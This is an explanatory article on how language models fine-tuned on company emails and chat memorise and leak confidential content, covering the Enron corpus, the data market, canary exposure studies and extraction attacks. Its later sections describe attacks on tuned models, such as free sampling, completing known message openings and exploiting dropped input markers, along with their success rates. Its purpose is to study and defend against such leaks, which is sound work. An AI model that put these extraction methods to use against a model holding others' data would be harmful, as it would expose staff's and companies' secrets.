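# Confidentiality risks of training AI models on internal emails and workplace messages

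## Workplace messages and the models trained on them

Organisations and AI developers train language models on employees' emails, chat threads and internal documents. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. After training on a company's messages, it can reproduce or paraphrase parts of them to people who had no right to read the originals. Some organisations train a model on their own messages for their own staff. AI developers also buy message archives, often from companies that are closing down.

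### How a model takes in a message

Suppose that Joan Pettifer, the finance director of an invented manufacturer, sends an email with the subject "Harrow" to the company's lawyer and its head of personnel:

> We will bid 42 million for Harrow Tools and close the Leeds site in March. Say nothing to Owen's team before the 9th. The deal folder password is plum-tractor-88.

Language models handle text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model assigns a probability, at every position in a text, to each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really followed becomes slightly more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the program tries to reduce the loss

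$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model that has never seen the email might give "Harrow" (treated here as one token) a probability of 1 in 100,000 after the words "We will bid 42 million for", which adds about 11.5 to the loss. If training raised that probability to one half, the contribution would fall to about 0.7. Common phrases such as "We will" add little to the loss from the start, so the strongest corrections come from the parts of the message that are hardest to guess, such as the target, the price or a password. The formula does not separate Pettifer's writing style, which the company may want the model to learn, from the facts in her message.

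Developers first apply this procedure to huge collections of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, specific set of texts. Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023), in *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, tuned a model on real corporate emails in two ways that resemble office products. For an autocomplete tool, each training example paired an instruction containing an email's subject line with the body of that email. Pettifer's message would become a request to write an email with the subject "Harrow", with her three sentences as the correct answer. A colleague who later types the same subject is asking for the text that training made more probable. The other tool sorted emails into seven folders. Its users would expect it to return only a folder name, but its training data also contained the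 emails.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA leaves a table $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin tables $B$ and $A$, so the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, the correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Engineers call the trained correction a LoRA adapter. Pettifer's email now affects only the adapter, so detaching it restores the original model, with no trace of the Harrow bid. While the adapter is attached, though, the model has had the same kind of training on the same sentences as in ordinary fine-tuning. Because adapters are small, a company can also keep several,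 such as one for finance and another for sales.

Retrieval lets a model use a message without being trained on it, so the model's weights do not change. Pettifer's email stays in the mail system. When the lawyer asks an assistant what the company will pay for Harrow, a search program finds the email and adds its text to the model's input, and the model uses it to answer. Slack's assistant, Slackbot, can summarise long conversations and cite its sources, and Stanford UIT, the university's IT department, advises staff to check those citations before relying on a summary.

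The important difference for confidentiality is when someone can check permission. A retrieval system can check the access control list, which records who may open each message, before every search. If Owen asks about Harrow, the search can skip the email. If Pettifer deletes it, later searches cannot find it. A trained model has only weights that the email helped to set, so there is no separate copy to withhold or delete.

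### What the messages contain and who may read them

Most web text was published by choice, whereas colleagues write to each other assuming their messages will not be published, and they do not sort them by sensitivity. One mailbox can hold a pay dispute, a sick note, a lawyer's opinion on a lawsuit, the terms of an unannounced deal, a password and gossip about a coworker. Pettifer's email alone contains three different kinds of secrets, and disclosing each would harm the company in a different way.

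Messages also repeat one another. The lawyer replies to Pettifer with her text quoted underneath, and the head of personnel forwards the thread to an assistant. The archive then holds several copies of the bid, some in the mailboxes of people Pettifer never wrote to. The same information can also appear in several systems. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper on the trade in chat archives, gives the example of a fault that stops an employee from logging in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution and a code repository stores the fix. Buyers value these linked records because they show a piece of work from beginning to end. The links also make a secret hard to remove, since deleting the email leaves the Slack discussion in place.

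Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, inside or outside the organisation. If an employee learns from a company chatbot about a planned site closure that he is not entitled to know about, confidentiality has failed, as it would if a newspaper had printed the news. Entitlement depends on both the message and the reader, so working for the same company is not enough.

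Personal privacy is a different interest, and it belongs to the individual whom the information concerns. Researchers usually study it through personal identifiers (PII), which are names, phone numbers and other details that identify a person, alone or in combination. Deleting Owen's name from Pettifer's email would still leave the price, the closure and the password, so the email would be just as useful to a rival bidder. Conversely, Pettifer's office phone number identifies her, but every colleague can find it in the directory. A salary or a diagnosis raises both privacy and confidentiality concerns. Published counts of leaked PII can blur this distinction. Sun and colleagues, for example, include company names, dollar amounts and dates in theirs.

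### Models tuned for an organisation's own staff

An organisation that tunes a model on its own messages usually wants it to write or sort text as its employees do. A general model does not know the firm's product names, the layout of its reports or the tone it takes with an angry customer. Fine-tuning can teach the model these details so that employees don't have to explain them in every request. Suppliers have made tuning easier. In May 2025, for instance, Microsoft announced Copilot Tuning, a service for tuning models on a customer's own data. The supply of text is growing too. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (November 2026) described increasing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. Employers can use such text for retrieval as well as training, but only training puts it into the model's weights.

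The organisation has an incentive to protect its own secrets, which reduces the risk somewhat. But it may give the finished model to hundreds of employees, nearly all of whom had access to only a small part of the archive. It may also know little about how the model was trained. When Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, OpenAI did not disclose whether the service used adapters, which weights it held fixed or whether it applied any privacy technique. A customer without these details has to test the tuned model to find out what confidential information it reveals.

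### The market in company archives

Outside developers want the same messages to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with office software. Public text contains few records of people doing such work. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, told 科创板日报 that AI labs have largely finished scraping the internet and now need real interactions between people.

Companies that are closing have become suppliers of AI training data. SimpleClosure, a US firm that handles the paperwork of shutting a startup, launched a marketplace called Asset Hub in 2026, where founders can sell what they have built to AI companies, research laboratories and other businesses. One early seller was the captioning company cielo24. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes article, reports that cielo24's chief executive, Shanna Johnson, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails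 and work tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which helped pay the company's bills.

Most sales bring in less. heise's *Lucrative internal data* relays SimpleClosure's figures from the same Forbes article: almost 100 data sets sold for more than a million dollars in total, typically at $10,000 to $100,000 each, with higher prices for health and finance companies. If the total was only a little over a million, most sellers must have received sums near the bottom of that range. By October, Asset Hub had grown to more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news digest of the magazine's reporting. These totals include source code as well as messages, so the price of messages alone is hard to isolate. In one case where code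 was priced separately, the founder Keelan Miskell received about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its files and chats in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

Large AI companies have also entered the market. In August 2026, Google bid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, an archive of about 1.9 billion emails according to a court filing reported in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its model Grok, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026). Protege, which helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million in data deals of all kinds by mid-August 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

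Companies that are not failing also receive offers for their data. Eight days after the software startup Warmly announced that HubSpot would acquire it, the data company Mercor wrote to Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Slack chats, code records, files and transcripts of staff meetings, 科创板日报 reported, and Greenwald turned down this offer and similar ones that followed. On a sales page titled *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor invites working businesses to connect their messaging, email, finance and personnel systems for a single automated extraction. Payment depends on the volume and depth of the data and on how many tools the company connects, so a seller has a financial reason to include more. Mercor also pays a bonus to people who refer another company.

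Some buyers use the messages to build "reinforcement learning gyms", which TechSpot describes as simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks and training rewards the behaviour that succeeds. Real archives supply the clutter that makes the simulation realistic. An agent in a gym may read Pettifer's email as part of a task without being trained to predict its words, so experiments with next-token training on email only partly apply to this use. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released tests comparing real archives with the alternatives, so it is unclear how much real archives help.

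Sellers and brokers argue that anonymisation makes the data safe. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* promises that personal data, credentials and other sensitive information will be removed before any buyer receives a data set. Mercor advertises a process that masks more than 60 types of identifier, including personal, business and health information, while "preserving business context and structure". Masking identifiers conflicts with preserving context, because an agent can learn how a takeover proceeds only from messages that still describe one, and a description of the Harrow bid may identify Harrow even without the name. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* quotes the US privacy organisation's general counsel, who doubts that anonymisation can fully remove even the privacy risk.

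When a company closes, there are also few people left with both the standing and the motive to protect its secrets. The proceeds of a sale usually go to senior creditors and investors, while the employees who wrote the messages typically receive nothing. Customers and suppliers whose words appear in the same threads may not know about the sale. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, but that no US federal law forbids such sales. European law is stricter. Constantin points out that a defunct company there cannot sell data it never had a right to sell.

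### The Enron corpus

Researchers who want to measure these risks need real corporate messages, and companies do not publish theirs. The main exception is Enron, a Houston energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected the company's emails for an investigation of western power markets that it opened in 2002, and released them to the public. The version that most researchers use contains roughly half a million messages from about 150 people, many of them senior managers. The emails cover both business and private life. The subset that Sun and colleagues used has folders for deal discrepancies, online trading and personal mail.

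Nearly all public experiments on corporate email use this collection. Anyone can download it, so one team can repeat another's work, and a researcher who extracts a name from a model tuned on the emails can check whether the name occurs in them. The same experiment on the email of a company still in business would expose its staff, and the company's lawyers probably wouldn't let anyone publish the results.

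The Enron email corpus predates the widespread use of workplace chat, so it lacks the short, informal threads common in Slack and Teams. It also lacks login credentials for today's online services. In these respects, experiments on Enron may understate how much sensitive material a current archive would expose.

The fame of the Enron emails distorts results in the other direction. The emails have been public for two decades, and the research group EleutherAI included them in the Pile, an open collection of training text that it released in 2020. Most large models were probably pretrained on at least some of them. If a fine-tuned model then produces the name of Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, the name may come from fine-tuning, from the emails in its pretraining data or from news reports about the scandal. For their email-sorting model, Sun and colleagues sampled the same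 number of outputs from the model before fine-tuning and discarded every identifier that it had also produced. This correction is sensible but incomplete, since the original model may have memorized names that did not appear in the sample. They omitted the step for the autocomplete model because more of its output was obviously specific to Enron, but details specific to Enron can also come from pretraining.

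The email headers in the Enron corpus name each message's sender and recipients, but the corpus does not include the company's rules about who could open which files. Researchers can therefore show that a model reproduces a message far more easily than they can determine whether a given employee was entitled to see it.

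## How a model comes to store particular messages

Suppose Pettifer's assistant sends a one-line email: "The door code for the deal room is 730418." Someone chose the six digits at random. A model trained on thousands of office emails can learn that digits follow the words "door code", but unrelated messages can't help it predict which digits. Its best general prediction gives each of the ten digits an equal chance at every position, so the code adds 6 × ln 10, or about 13.8, to the loss (counting each digit as one token). Training can reduce that loss only by changing the weights to favour 730418 after those words, which stores information in them that only this email could have supplied.

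Most of an email teaches the model general patterns. The model gets better at predicting "Please find the revised contract attached" by learning how people write at work, which also helps it predict emails outside the training data. A takeover price is only partly predictable from such patterns. Earlier deals may suggest a figure in the tens of millions, but the model can learn the exact figure of 42 million only from a message about Harrow.

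A model starts memorising particular messages before it overfits, that is, before it gets worse on other text while still improving on its training data. Engineers detect overfitting by holding back some messages and measuring the loss on them after each pass through the training data. This check cannot show whether the model has stored a door code that appears only in the training messages. The average loss on the held-back messages keeps falling while the model gets better at greetings, product names and sentence structure, and the model can store the code during the same period.

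In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result, stopping when the loss on held-back text was lowest. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model completed the number. In a related experiment on a twentieth of the news text, memorisation increased until the tenth pass, when the loss on other text was also lowest, and then stopped increasing. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not prevent memorisation. It also took little storage, since the researchers could still extract a planted number after rounding the model's weights until they took up about 0.6 megabytes, roughly a third of the compressed size of the news text.

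### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a secret that researchers plant in the training data. Nobody has a full list of the secrets in a real archive, so a researcher who finds no leak may have looked for the wrong ones. With a canary, the researcher knows the secret, how many copies of it the training data contains, and which other secrets could have been planted instead.

Carlini and colleagues measured how well a model had memorised a canary with a score called exposure. For the door code, the researcher asks the trained model how probable it finds each of the million possible codes after the words "The door code for the deal room is", and sorts them from most to least probable. The position of the true code in that list is its rank, and

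$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true one}).$$

The first term is $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 19.9. If 730418 ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 10. At rank 500,000, it is 1, which is typical for a code the model has never trained on. An intermediate score can still matter. If the true code is at rank 1,000, a burglar who tries codes in the model's order needs 1,000 attempts, compared with an average of about half a million without the model.

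Exposure compares the secret with others of the same form, so it doesn't depend on how predictable the rest of the sentence is. It does not measure how likely a user is to see the secret. In one experiment, the canary "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion possibilities and was about 15 times as probable as the next one. But the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so a user who let it complete the sentence would have got a wrong number.

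The researchers also tested Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Google trained its model on the emails of millions of users. The team planted random phrases between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The model showed no measurable memorisation of phrases that appeared only once. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached about 10, still too low for the team to extract the phrase.

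The results for the Enron emails were more worrying. The secrets were real social security and credit card numbers that employees had sent. The researchers trained a separate small model on the messages of each employee who had sent at least one such number. They tested ten numbers and extracted three. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36. A credit card number has 16 digits, so an exposure of 36 would mean that the model ranked the true number about 145,000th out of ten quadrillion possibilities, even though the researchers did not extract it.

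### Repeated messages

The number of times a string appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model reproduces it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, among 75,000 other training examples. They trained LoRA adapters for four models of one to two billion weights, making three passes through the data. Then they gave each model the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number. The table gives the percentage of addresses and numbers that the models produced.

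| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |

These figures don't establish a safe number of copies. In a second set of runs, the researchers chose each model's training settings according to how well the model did its tasks. Gemma-3-1B then produced 94 per cent of the strings with ten copies, compared with 1 per cent in the table. It also produced about 30 per cent of the strings with a single copy, although this figure varied widely between runs. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell from exposure which strings a model would produce. In comparisons between a string that a model produced and one that it did not, the produced string had the higher exposure only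 69 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

Quoted replies multiply the copies of a sentence in an email archive. Suppose Pettifer, the lawyer and the head of personnel exchange six replies about Harrow, and each reply quotes everything before it. Seven messages then contain the sentence about the bid. Each message sits in three mailboxes, so an archive of those mailboxes holds 21 copies. After three passes, the model has trained on the sentence 63 times, although Pettifer wrote it once. In the table, 20 copies were enough for about 94 per cent of strings in two of the four models. The comparison is rough, because Noor and colleagues used identical copies, while quoted emails pick up new line breaks and surrounding text.

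Mailing lists and signatures duplicate text even faster. An announcement to a list of 400 people may enter the archive 400 times, and a signature puts the same mobile number under every message its owner sends. Much of this text, such as legal disclaimers, is harmless, but urgent and sensitive matters also tend to produce long threads, so a secret deal may be among the most heavily copied subjects in the archive. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Carlini and colleagues removed quoted text and company-wide mail before training on the Enron emails, so their three extractions did not depend on this kind of copying.

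An experiment at OpenAI suggests that the way a company splits its threads into training examples also affects what a model stores. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite rough emails in a formal style, with a four-digit code at the end of the correct answer. If the rough draft also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and stored almost nothing. If the researchers blanked it out of the draft, the models had to store it. The team repeated the comparison on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, using customer questions to a bank. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances of a visible code, but reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances of a hidden one.

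This result suggests that when a thread enters training as one long document, the quoted repeats add less to memorisation than their number implies. The model has to predict the bid from its weights the first time, but can copy it from the earlier text after that. When each reply is a separate example, the model has to predict the bid from its weights each time. An autocomplete tool trained to write an email from its subject line resembles the hidden-code case, because the word "Harrow" in the subject does not reveal the price. However, low exposure for visible codes does not guarantee confidentiality, because models can also memorise identifiers that appear only in their inputs.

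Code repeats itself in much the same way as email, and Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) measured the effect of repetition on larger models in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* They fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2, a model for programmers, on 20,000 files of Java code. Then they gave each model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The smallest version, with 3 billion weights, completed 4.9 per cent of passages that occurred once, 23.7 per cent of those that occurred twice, 45.1 per cent of those that occurred three times and 63.1 per cent of those that occurred more often. Java is formulaic, so some of these completions did not come from memorising the new files. Before fine-tuning, the model already completed 26.3 per cent of the most-copied passages. Fine-tuning therefore added about 37 percentage points for those passages, but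 only 2.5 points for passages that occurred once. The loss on held-back files did not rise during training, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the memorisation.

How well a model memorises a message depends on the size of the training data as well as the number of copies. The *Hubble* (2025) models, built to study memorisation, were pretrained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with sensitive text inserted. A password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller collection than in the larger one. This helps to reconcile the Smart Compose result with the others. Ten thousand copies among a billion sequences is one in 100,000, which is close to the share of a single copy in Noor and colleagues' data, where the model also rarely reproduced text that appeared once. A company that fine-tunes on a small archive gives each message a much larger share of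 the training data than it would have in pretraining.

### Training passes, model size and context

Each extra training pass over the data acts much like adding another copy of every message. With the 3-billion-weight StarCoder2, Salerno and colleagues extracted 45.9 per cent of the most-copied passages after one pass, 59.5 per cent after two and 63.1 per cent after three. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a similar rise with Enron emails in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Extraction was close to zero before fine-tuning. After five passes over the emails, 18 to 35 per cent of what the attacks returned was correct, depending on the attack.

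Developers have a good reason to make many passes over the same training data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when the model Olmo3-7B was trained on worked solutions to problems, repeating a small set improved test results more than making fewer passes over a larger one. After 16 passes, the model predicted nearly every next token of its training answers correctly, whether the set held 200 or 3,200 examples. The researchers supplied the correct preceding text at each step, so this does not show that the model could recite whole answers without help. But a company that picks the version with the best test results may also pick one that has stored a great deal of its training data.

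Larger models memorise more of their pretraining data. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, memorisation grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The evidence for fine-tuning is less consistent. Salerno and colleagues concluded that smaller models are more vulnerable, based on the most-copied passages, for which fine-tuning added 37 percentage points in the 3-billion-weight model and 31 in the 15-billion-weight one. For passages that occurred once, twice or three times, fine-tuning added more in the largest model (5, 28 and 42 points) than in the smallest (2.5, 17 and 33). A company therefore shouldn't assume that using a smaller model will better protect its confidential messages.

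The length of the prompt affects how much stored text an experiment can find. When Salerno and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 100 tokens to 250, the smallest model's rate for the most-copied passages rose from 63.1 to 81.5 per cent. The weights were the same in both tests, so the shorter prompt had missed text that the model had stored. Workplace email naturally supplies long prompts, since someone who replies to a thread gives the model all the earlier messages.

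### LoRA settings

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which may limit what a model stores. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found strong support for this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, with up to 20 copies of each text, then generated 1,000 samples from each model and checked them with a plagiarism detector. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies, the detector flagged more than half of the samples as paraphrases of training text. With LoRA, it found almost no copying, regardless of model size or how many times each text was repeated.

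Noor and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, but two of their four models produced every string that had 50 copies in the training data. Wang and Li had started each sample with only a marker that opens a text, while Noor and colleagues supplied the words that came just before the secret. A tuned model might never mention Harrow unprompted and still complete the sentence "We will bid 42 million for" with that name. Near-zero copying in random samples is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored nothing.

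LoRA does appear to reduce memorisation when researchers use more direct tests. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in models trained on medical records that stay at separate institutions, LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B.

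Several settings change how much an adapter stores. Its rank is the width of the two thin tables $B$ and $A$, and a scaling factor determines how strongly their product changes the original weights. Wang and Li found that raising the scaling factor alone made a few outputs very similar to training texts and hurt performance on the task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some numbers during training, reduced the similarity with little loss of performance. Carlini and colleagues, however, found that dropout had no effect on canaries. The results may differ because similarity in random samples is a less sensitive measure.

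Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, examined which weights store the most. In the models discussed here, tables called queries and keys determine which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, while value and output tables determine what information passes between them. Savine trained adapters for one type of table at a time in LLaMA-2 7B, using short medical reports, then tried to tell training reports from others by the probabilities the model gave them. With rank-1 adapters on the queries or keys, a training report scored higher than one not used in training 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent for the output tables and 80 per cent for the values. Memorisation increased with rank up to about rank 50, then levelled off. Avoiding the value and output tables to reduce memorisation could also limit task performance, because earlier work on LoRA found that adapting them improves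 performance the most.

### Timing and other messages

Whether a model stores a message also depends on when the message appears in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B eight copies of each code in the first, middle or last fifth of training. When every training step could change the weights by the same amount, median exposure was 3.7 for the early codes and 13.3, the maximum, for the late ones. But engineers often make the steps smaller as training goes on, and with that schedule exposure was 8.8 for the early codes and 1.3 for the late ones. Putting the most sensitive messages first, as *Hubble* recommends for pretraining, could therefore make a model more likely to store them in fine-tuning.

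The rest of the training data can make a rare secret easier to store. In experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other codes appeared many more times. The model may learn from the frequent codes to link a code to its surrounding text, and then do the same for rare ones. Repeated reference numbers in an archive might similarly make it easier for a model to store a door code that someone sent only a few times.

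Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that training on later text can make a model output email addresses it saw earlier. They inserted addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia articles, each address only once, and tested GPT-2-XL repeatedly during training. The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did so after further training on text with similar names. When the researchers removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that stage of training, the model no longer output 167 of 177 such addresses. Companies often use one format for all addresses, so their archives contain many such overlaps. A company that tests its model once and then updates it with new messages may miss old addresses that the update has made extractable.

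Further training can also make old text harder to extract. Salerno and colleagues recovered 54.9 per cent of a sample of pretraining passages from the largest StarCoder2 before fine-tuning and 23.5 per cent afterwards. But developers cannot rely on this to remove a secret, because Borkar and colleagues saw some forgotten addresses return later in training.

### Exact wording and learned facts

A model can reveal a message without repeating its exact words. Savine gives an example from a medical report on kidney failure in newborns after "maternal nimesulide use" (nimesulide is a painkiller). One output matched the report exactly, another ended in "maternal nimesulide intake", and a third in "maternal use of nimesulide". The outputs scored 100, 85 and 54 per cent when measured by the longest matching run of words, but all three disclosed the same fact. A rival bidder would learn as much from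 "Harrow is worth 42 million to us" as from Pettifer's own sentence. Counts of exact matches, including those for code passages above, therefore understate what a model can disclose.

Looser measures bring a different problem, because a model may guess a fact that it never stored. It might say that the Leeds site will close because newspapers have reported falling orders there. Researchers can separate the two by comparing models trained with and without a given text. Xiong and colleagues call the difference counterfactual memorisation. For a text $x$,

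$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average score on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{average score on } x \text{ without it}.$$

If models trained without Pettifer's email gave March as the closing date 2 per cent of the time, and models trained with it did so 40 per cent of the time, the email would have raised the rate by 38 percentage points. Training a new model for every message would cost too much, so researchers usually train a few models and leave a different group of texts out of each.

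This method works best for a fact that appears in only one place. If a Slack discussion also gives the closing date, a model trained without Pettifer's email may name March just as often. The email's score would then be close to zero, even though the model still reveals the closure. Researchers also have less evidence about business facts than about codes and phone numbers, which they prefer to study because they can list all the alternatives. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that abstract facts about a person may not behave as codes do, and the same may be true of a takeover plan.

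## How stored messages are drawn out of a model

An attacker trying to extract the Harrow email from a tuned model usually has to use the same chat window or programming interface as every other user. Some interfaces return only text, while others also report the probability the model gave each token, which makes several attacks more accurate. The attacker may also have the opening lines of a message, a list of names that could fill a gap in it, or an older version of the model.

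*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines three attacks by what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the messages and tries to collect as many real identifiers from them as possible. In reconstruction, the attacker has a message with a name blanked out and tries to fill the gap. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name. The team fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.6 billion weights, on Enron emails, European court cases and reviews of clinics, then attacked the tuned models.

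### Sampling without knowing the messages

An attacker who knows nothing about the archive can let the model write freely and search the output for names. Lukas and colleagues sent each fine-tuned model 15,000 empty prompts, collected about four million tokens per model, and ran name-recognition software over the text. GPT-2 had already learned some names from the web, so they discarded every identifier that also appeared in a larger sample from the model before fine-tuning.

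GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) produced 7.2 per cent of the identifiers in its Enron training emails. Only 35 per cent of the identifiers in its output came from those emails, and an attacker who sees only text cannot easily tell which ones. On the court cases, the attack found 23 per cent of the identifiers, and 30 per cent of those it produced were genuine. Longer sampling found more identifiers, but a smaller share of them were genuine, down from half after 500,000 tokens. The attack is also cheap, since four million tokens would have cost between $1.60 and $240 at the prices the team quoted for commercial models.

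The researchers repeated the attack on models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one sentence can affect the trained model. They still recovered about 3 per cent of the identifiers in the court cases and 2.1 to 2.3 per cent of those in the Enron emails. The limit applies to each sentence separately, and a name can occur in hundreds of sentences.

A name extracted this way usually appears without the message it came from. In the court-case experiment, many of the names in the sampled sentences were real, but there was almost no sign that the model had memorised whole sentences. An attacker might learn that Harrow Tools appears somewhere in the manufacturer's email, but not that anyone planned to buy it. During a secret takeover, the name alone could still start a rumour.

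Commercial fine-tuning services are open to the same attack. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune a model that sorted emails by returning a folder name. When they left out the marker that had ended each training input, the model wrote running text instead. They sent 1,800 requests, half empty and half containing random web text, and collected about 250,000 tokens. After they removed identifiers that the untuned model also produced, 256 from the Enron emails remained, about 4 per cent of the total. These included 92 names of organisations, 51 names of people and 28 dollar amounts. Only about one in 40 of the identifiers in the output was genuine, so an attacker would have had a lot of checking to do. But a sorting tool that normally returns only labels may still disclose text from the emails it was trained on.

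Models can also reproduce whole training texts. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on about 5,000 mathematics and coding problems, then asked them for questions on roughly 400 topics and collected an average of 100 responses per topic. They used only the text of the responses. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.4 per cent of its training questions almost word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1.9 per cent of a different set. An outsider who can add examples to the training data can raise such rates several-fold.

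### Completing a known beginning

Attackers often know how a message starts. A colleague may have received the first lines of Pettifer's thread, and many business letters open with standard wording. The attacker gives the model the opening and reads the continuation.

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine measured how often they could extract phone numbers from models trained on real email. They mixed 2,000 Enron emails that contained a phone number with 14,500 others. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training data. The rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 emails in each group. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two small models, making three passes through the data. They then gave each model the text before the phone number and took the most probable token at every step.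 An attempt counted as a success only if every digit was right.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The small drop for Llama between three and four copies is within what chance would produce in groups of 250.

These rates are far higher than those of Noor and colleagues, who tested the same Llama model and recovered none of the strings that appeared once. Both teams used adapters of the same rank and made three passes over the training data. But Al Sahili and his co-authors made each adjustment to the weights up to 20 times as large, and adjusted them after every four examples instead of every 64. They also targeted phone numbers in real emails, whose other contents may have given hints. A company has to test its own model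 to know which result applies, because ordinary training choices can move the recovery rate from zero to a third.

A subject line can serve as the known beginning of an email. Sun and colleagues tuned their autocomplete model on only 149 emails, then prompted it five times with each subject line to produce the body. The output contained 236 identifiers from the training emails, 28 per cent of the total. With 255 subject lines from emails outside the training data, the team still recovered 223 identifiers, but needed 1,275 requests instead of 745. About 13 per cent of the identifiers in the output were genuine when the subject lines came from the training emails, and 6 per cent when they did not. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages, but the counts fit the order given here.) An employee who uses such a tool to write about an unrelated subject may therefore see details from a colleague's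 email without trying to.

If the most probable continuation is wrong, the attacker can ask for several random ones. Suppose a single answer contains the secret with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $n$ answers contains it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each answer has a 1 per cent chance ($q$) of revealing a secret, 100 answers give a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy testing, measures leakage over repeated attempts as well as single ones, because a single attempt can miss a secret that a patient attacker would find. In practice, the gain from repeated attempts may be small. When Noor and colleagues drew ten random answers for each planted string, success rose by at most five percentage points over the single most probable answer, and in some cases it fell. Most of their strings seem to have been either easy to recover or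 almost impossible.

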